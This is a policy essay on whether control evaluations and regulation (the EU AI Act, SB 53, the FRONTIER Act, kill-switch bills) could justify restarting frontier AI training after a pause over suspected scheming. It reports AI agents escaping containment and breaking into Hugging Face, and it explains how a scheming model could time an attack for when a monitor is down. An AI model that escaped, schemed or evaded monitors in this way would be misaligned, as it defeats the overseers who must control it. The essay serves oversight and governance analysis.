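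Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the more useful terms, Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may request redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI employees tell Apollo something it can't establish independently, Apollo needs the company's formal confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

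Such rights let readers know that something is missing, though they still have to trust the evaluator about what it was. For example, METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, an inconvenient finding for the company. But Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and that METR said the public version left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

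Readers have more reason to trust an evaluator that doesn't depend on the company. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control. It also asks that frontier companies neither own nor govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. Goodfire doesn't seem to fit these standards well. Zvi thinks its assignment resembles contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may still help OpenAI make its models safer, but it would be a poor choice to certify that training can resume.

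An evaluator can also depend on a company for access. OpenAI first planned for the Hugging Face investigators to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they pointed out that theirs were incomplete. METR says this greatly strengthened the inquiry. But OpenAI could have refused, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited again has some reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and the biggest difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners.

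### Leaks to rivals

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors, and Anthropic gives this as its reason for usually withholding the architecture of its models. One evaluator, METR, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Attackers could also steal secrets from an evaluator, since an organisation that knows the weaknesses of several frontier companies is an obvious target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

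These are good reasons to control what information evaluators take out of the company, but weaker reasons to limit what they see while working there. OpenAI kept the pilot on its own devices, and its new protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Such precautions make it harder to pass information on, though an evaluator could still remember a clever training method.

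Secrecy about architecture should also be less of an obstacle to a control evaluation than to most reviews. An evaluator checking whether a red team could break out needs access to the network plans, the monitors, the attack records and the people who respond to alarms. Some of this is highly sensitive for security, but little of it would help a rival train a better model. Where a company must withhold evidence from the public, Barrett and colleagues suggest that it state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and let trusted reviewers examine it. Commercial secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the number of attacks and how many succeeded.

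### Checking the repairs

The pilot at OpenAI examined the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with an expanded system and repairs that METR and Redwood Research still had not verified three weeks later. The repairs may all have worked, but the outside evidence was about a system that the company no longer used.

The people who found the known flaws should be able to recheck them fairly quickly. A company could agree in advance not to resume training until they had done so and a new team had attacked the repaired system. Each report would need to list the changes that would make it out of date. Otherwise the company could keep citing a favourable report after replacing half the safeguards.

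Checking a company's result becomes difficult for outsiders if the safeguards change every week and a test takes three weeks. Evaluators embedded in the company could help by examining changes as engineers make them and calling for a full test only when a change is large. But they would have to avoid designing the repairs, or they would be approving their own work.

### Boards with the power to stop work

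An evaluator can find a serious weakness but have no power to keep training stopped. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. One remedy is to send the findings to a board committee that can overrule management.

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, part of its nonprofit parent's board, that can require the company to reduce risks or halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. These delays concerned releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company has not published how it interprets the committee's right to approve "safety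 and security" decisions, so it is unclear whether restarting training would need the committee's approval.

The group found no public evidence that the committee has any dedicated staff, and its members serve part time. All except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they oversee. It is also not known whether, before the July attack, anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it was not required. The committee could not have overruled that advice if it never heard about it. Giving the committee a few technical staff of its own, and the evaluators' full reports before management can redact them, would cost little compared with a halted training run.

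## Whether regulators would accept control evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and restart training in 2026. To take over that decision, a regulator would need the power to stop training, a standard that a control result could meet, and people able to judge it. By December 2026, the main laws in force in Europe and the United States each lacked at least one of these, and the bill that came closest to supplying all three had not passed.

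### Laws in force

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, and they must consider loss of control among those risks. A signatory that stopped training over suspected scheming would therefore have to judge the risks acceptable before resuming, though it would make that judgement itself.

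OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Code and California's law, suggests that a control argument could support a judgement that a risk is acceptable. To make that judgement, OpenAI considers how likely and how large the harm is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. If the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the company may approve further development and internal use. The procedure doesn't require proof that the model has good aims. But this is OpenAI's reading of the rules, and the European Commission could read them more strictly.

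OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control also suggest where a control argument would stop working. At tier 2, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At tier 3, people who monitor the model and its reasoning can no longer reliably tell whether it is evading their control, so a control argument would have to rest almost entirely on containment. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. To use them as a capability ceiling, a regulator would need a test that shows when a model has moved from one tier to the next.

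The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can judge a control result by evaluating the model or appointing independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale in the EU and impose fines. The Act gives it no express power to halt a training run, and the Commission would struggle to act against a model not yet offered for sale in Europe. A developer that expects to sell there still has a reason to satisfy the Commission early, because the Commission could keep the finished model off the market.

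California's SB 53 covers a model's use inside the company as well as its release. Counsel Stack's copy of the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The state's attorney general can seek up to a million dollars for each violation but can't stop training.

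SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company could make a control criterion legally binding by including it there. The penalty would be small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but breaking a published condition would also be embarrassing. However, the law rewards vagueness, because a framework that promises less is harder to violate.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits from 2028. Like California's law, both deal mainly with transparency, incident reports and checks on what companies do. Audits would support a control criterion if auditors could examine the red team's records, but a weak control evaluation could easily pass an audit that checks only whether the company followed its framework.

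The federal government can already intervene in some ways. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. This measure is quick and forceful, but it restricts only who may use a model, so a company could continue training.

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The auditor could review a control evaluation, and the committee could refuse a restart if the company gave it that authority. The Super Intelligence Force has not yet settled its recommendations. In October it was considering, among other questions, how officials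 could independently verify safety claims, which is the question that matters most for a control criterion.

### An order that says how it ends

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would supply the missing power by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

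A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the same scale as in California's law, arising from a single incident such as a model evading its developer's control. It is imminent if the risk itself is "present or impending", even if no disaster is about to happen. The Secretary would not have to show that a model was scheming. A model suspected of scheming could pose such a risk if its safeguards were weak, and a good result in a control evaluation would be direct evidence that the risk was no longer material.

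The single-incident requirement excludes some of the harms that critics of control fear most. A model that slowly undermined a company's safety research might never cause one identifiable incident, and neither might the honest but mistaken research that worries Wentworth.

An emergency order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the risk. The Secretary could also limit the suspension to training that lacks specified safeguards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that the Secretary must lift the order once the company meets the stated conditions or the risk has passed. The Secretary could therefore make passing a control evaluation the condition for lifting the order, and a company that passed would be entitled to resume training.

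The company might also be able to resume by waiting. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a fresh finding. If a final order followed a full-length provisional one, the company could wait out both in about four and a half months without improving anything. The Secretary also bears the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. In a pause over scheming, there may be no new evidence about the model's aims after 90 days, and training would restart unless the Secretary could justify the order again.

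There is good reason for these limits, since without them one official could stop a company indefinitely over a suspicion that no test can settle. But an exit criterion works the opposite way, keeping training stopped until the developer meets it. The Secretary could narrow this difference by basing each renewal on the state of the safeguards, which is easier to establish than the model's aims.

### Weighing benefits against risk

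Emergency orders would be rare. For routine supervision, the bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a federally licensed, independent verification organisation. This organisation would assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company.

Safeguards would be adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Control evidence could help meet this standard, because better containment lowers the probability of harm. But the standard sets no fixed limit on risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the safeguards leave a 2 per cent chance of it, so the expected loss is $20 billion. With the same safeguards and red-team result, a model expected to bring $30 billion in benefits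 would pass and one expected to bring $10 billion would fail.

A company could therefore improve its case by forecasting larger benefits. During a pause, the forecast would be especially unreliable because the model wouldn't exist yet. Comparing benefits with harms also doesn't work for harms such as human extinction, because people disagree widely about how much weight to give them. A fixed limit on the chance that safeguards fail would be less flexible, but a red team's results could help show whether the limit was met, even if people disagreed about the model's value.

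The bill addresses the problem of competence by using licensed assessors. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that this arrangement uses specialists' expertise while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria and intervenes only in an emergency. An assessor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to describe any serious limit on that access in its report. The report would go to the government and the company at the same time. These terms are better than those OpenAI gave its outside evaluators in 2026, when only the company received the full report on its monitoring.

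Each developer would choose its own assessor and could look for a lenient one, which is the weak point of the arrangement. The government could revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, or if its methods became obsolete. Revocation for inadequate protection may come too late, since the approved model may already have caused harm. Licensed assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury. That immunity might encourage more organisations to do the work, but careless assessors would face little legal risk.

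Another concern is that few organisations know how to run a control evaluation, and the bill's requirement of independence from the AI industry rules out some of those that do. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also criticises the bill for letting officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power, a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and escape the rules.

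The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original would override the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The new version would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict, and add audits of AI systems that help build new ones.

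Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, and he could veto a bill.

### Stopping without a rule for restarting

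The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to shut systems down or stop inference, the process by which a model produces outputs. The bill doesn't mention training, but an order to stop inference could also halt reinforcement learning, which depends on the model producing outputs to be graded.

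The trigger fits scheming unusually well because it includes a system that conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a system that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. But the incident must already have occurred, and outside red-teaming or other structured testing, so an unresolved suspicion would not be enough.

The exclusion for testing is sensible, because companies would otherwise be punished for provoking bad behaviour under safe conditions. But OpenAI might use it to argue that the break-in at Hugging Face doesn't count because it began in a cybersecurity evaluation. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing". The escape of 20 September would be easier to count because it happened during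 training.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to preserve the model and its records, and the department would verify the shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to decide. But the bill sets no test for turning a system back on. The department could ask for a control evaluation or proof of alignment, or could accept an assurance that the company had fixed the problem. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act unchanged, it would also have to reconcile them, since the FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only federal means of restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

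Sanders and Casar propose a broader halt, which would last until a new federal body was ready to review models. According to Crowell & Moring, Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in both chambers in September. Because the halt would end only when that body was ready, no company could end it early by passing a control evaluation. The new body could later choose to accept control evidence in its reviews.

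The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence leaves no such opening, because it depends on what a system can do. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says the ban would cover systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Safeguards can stop a model from using an ability without removing the ability. If any one of these abilities were enough, the ban might cover models that already exist, and even a perfect control result would not exempt them.

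The table compares these measures as they stood in December 2026.

| Measure | Power to stop training | What would allow a restart | Could a control result count? | Who would judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, in force | No express power, but the Commission can restrict sales | The developer judges the risk acceptable | Yes, on OpenAI's reading | The developer, with review by the Commission |
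| California's SB 53, in force | None | Nothing beyond the developer's own framework | Yes, if the framework includes it | The developer |
| White House accord, voluntary | None | No set condition | Possibly | An auditor and a board committee |
| FRONTIER Act, in committee | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | The criteria in the order, or its expiry | Yes | The Commerce Secretary, helped by licensed assessors |
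| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced | Indirect, and only after an incident | No stated test | At the department's discretion | The Department of Homeland Security |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, introduced | Yes | A federal body with rules and model reviews | Not for superintelligence; otherwise the new rules would decide | The new body |

### Safety cases in older industries

Supporters of a control criterion often point out that regulators in other dangerous industries already use safety cases. Britain introduced them for nuclear power in 1965 and has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992. The regulator sets the goal and each operator chooses how to meet it, which would suit AI companies whose safeguards change every few weeks.

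British regulators expect operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator may stop only when the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Someone must then take responsibility for the remaining risk, and the operator must keep the safety case up to date until it retires the system.

The duty to take reasonable precautions would be useful even where nobody can measure how often safeguards fail or reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe. A regulator could refuse a restart because a company had left out a cheap protection, such as storing agents' records where nobody can edit them. If an automatic shutdown had failed, as OpenAI's did in September, the regulator could ask why and require the company to show that it now worked.

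The duty doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe can make the calculated risk appear infinite, because the harm is so severe. They think the principle of reasonable practicability eases this problem, but it does so only if someone limits how much the harm counts. Otherwise, no precaution is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss, and a regulator applying the principle literally could never approve a restart.

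The bigger difference is that a scheming model, unlike a reactor or an aircraft, tries to defeat its safeguards. Suppose two safeguards fail independently, each on one day in a hundred. An accident that is equally likely on any day has a one in 10,000 chance of coinciding with both failures. A scheming model that can tell when the first safeguard is down will act on that day, so only the second can stop it, and its chance of getting past both is one in a hundred. If it can tell when both are down, it can wait for a day when that happens. Backup systems still help, but a regulator can't multiply their failure rates as it might for an aircraft's hydraulics.

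Security is the closer comparison. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have usually treated safety cases and security cases separately, and that applying safety case methods to security has proved difficult. Nuclear regulators do deal with deliberate attackers, however. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock assaults on power plants, in which the guards must hold off an attacking force of a predefined strength. This resembles a control evaluation, except that armed attackers don't become twice as capable within months, as AI models might.

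Regulators used to safety cases might also object to dividing a case into parts. Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals for separate safety cases for separate phases, such as the first stage of training, because decisions made in one phase affect the others. OpenAI's practice of linking each research job to a safety case could have this weakness. A narrow case has an advantage for a restart, though, because it claims only that the next stage is safe. A company could keep one continuing document for the model and add a section before each stage, so that a regulator could see which earlier assumptions still held.

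This tradition has taken a long time to develop. Car makers, for example, have an international standard that sets targets for how much particular protections must reduce risk. No equivalent exists for containing a scheming model. If such a model would almost certainly succeed without safeguards, and a regulator tolerated a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the safeguards would have to reduce the risk a thousandfold. A regulator could set that target now, but it would have no accepted method for checking whether a company had met it.

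### A customer that can refuse

A government that buys AI can set conditions without a new law. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) urged American defence and intelligence bodies to require control evaluations of the models they use. Pistillo and Stix wrote for Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for scheming and so might benefit from such a rule, but they also explained how it could fit into existing procedures.

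American defence policy already requires AI to be reliable (it does what it should and nothing undesirable) and governable (people can disengage it). Pistillo and Stix would test reliability by looking for scheming, and governability with control evaluations, in case the first tests miss a scheming model. They compare control measures to a second parachute, so they would accept control as necessary but not as a replacement for alignment evidence. This puts them closer to those who want both than to those who would resume training on control alone.

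The tests would begin in a controlled environment. Only a model that passed would move to realistic conditions, starting with low-stakes work on unclassified information. Evaluators would repeat both kinds of test there and send the model back for further study if its behaviour worried them. This resembles staged resumption, although it covers the use of a finished model rather than training.

Agencies would decide before testing which failure rates they could accept, how much time and access the red team would get, and how many tests it would run. Pistillo and Stix admit that nobody can yet name a precise threshold for scheming. They would use the rates to identify clearly intolerable results and would set stricter rates for sensitive uses such as warfare. They say the acceptable rate could be zero. An agency could require zero failures in its tests, but it couldn't establish that the true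 rate was zero.

Enforcement would come through contracts. In mid-2025 the Pentagon used flexible prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which can lead to larger production contracts if the prototype meets agreed measures of success. Pistillo and Stix recommend making control results one of those measures. A company that failed would lose the follow-on contract, but it could keep training and sell the model to someone else. The more lasting benefit might be that defence agencies would learn to specify and judge control evaluations before any regulator had to rely on one to end a pause.

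### Terms a regulator could accept

A regulator would be more likely to accept control evidence if it had set the tolerated risk before seeing the results. Neither the European Code nor the FRONTIER Act gives a number for that risk. Supporting a limit of 0.1 per cent for the whole run takes about 6,000 clean attempts if staff catch half of all attacks. A regulator that wanted the measured chance to be ten times lower, to allow for a red team weaker than the model, would need about 60,000.

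Few companies could produce that many independent attacks during a pause. The regulator would have to accept a higher risk, or combine a smaller test with other evidence, such as the red team's success in finding planted flaws and an explanation of why each safeguard should work. Either choice is defensible if the regulator makes it openly, but requiring a risk figure that no test could support and then approving the restart anyway would be much harder to defend.

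An expiry date would also make approval easier, because an official would be accepting the evidence for a limited period. OpenAI says it already records foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification for accepting a risk. The FRONTIER Act would require an assessor's report at least every six months, but that interval is too long to rely on alone. At the pace AISI estimated in February for cybersecurity tasks, a red team with a twofold lead over the model would lose that lead within six months.

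The bill partly makes up for this with a duty to report early. If the assessor concludes that new capabilities or changes to the model have invalidated an earlier approval, it has seven days to tell the government. The developer would then have up to three weeks to respond, and the section on assessments doesn't require it to stop training in the meantime. An approval that lapsed automatically at a measured capability ceiling would be safer, since the developer would have to stop before anyone argued about whether the old result still applied.

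Independent retesting would address a problem that arose in October, when OpenAI resumed training before METR and Redwood Research had verified its repairs. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings or check that a company had taken corrective action. An emergency order could keep training stopped until the retest was complete. If the Secretary had already published methods for such assessments, the bill would require their use before a finding of imminent risk. Publishing a method for control evaluations would therefore bind the government as well as help companies prepare.

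A duty to stop again matters because the model will change once training restarts. An emergency order would normally cover any model the company made by further training the suspended one, so the company could not escape the order by producing a new version. The Secretary could use this to permit a restart without lifting the order altogether, allowing training only while specified safeguards were working and the model remained below its ceiling. If either condition failed, the suspension would apply again. The company would know in advance when it had to stop, and the Secretary would not need to begin a new case after each alarm. But a final order lasts only 90 days, so these conditions would lapse halfway through a six-month training run unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.
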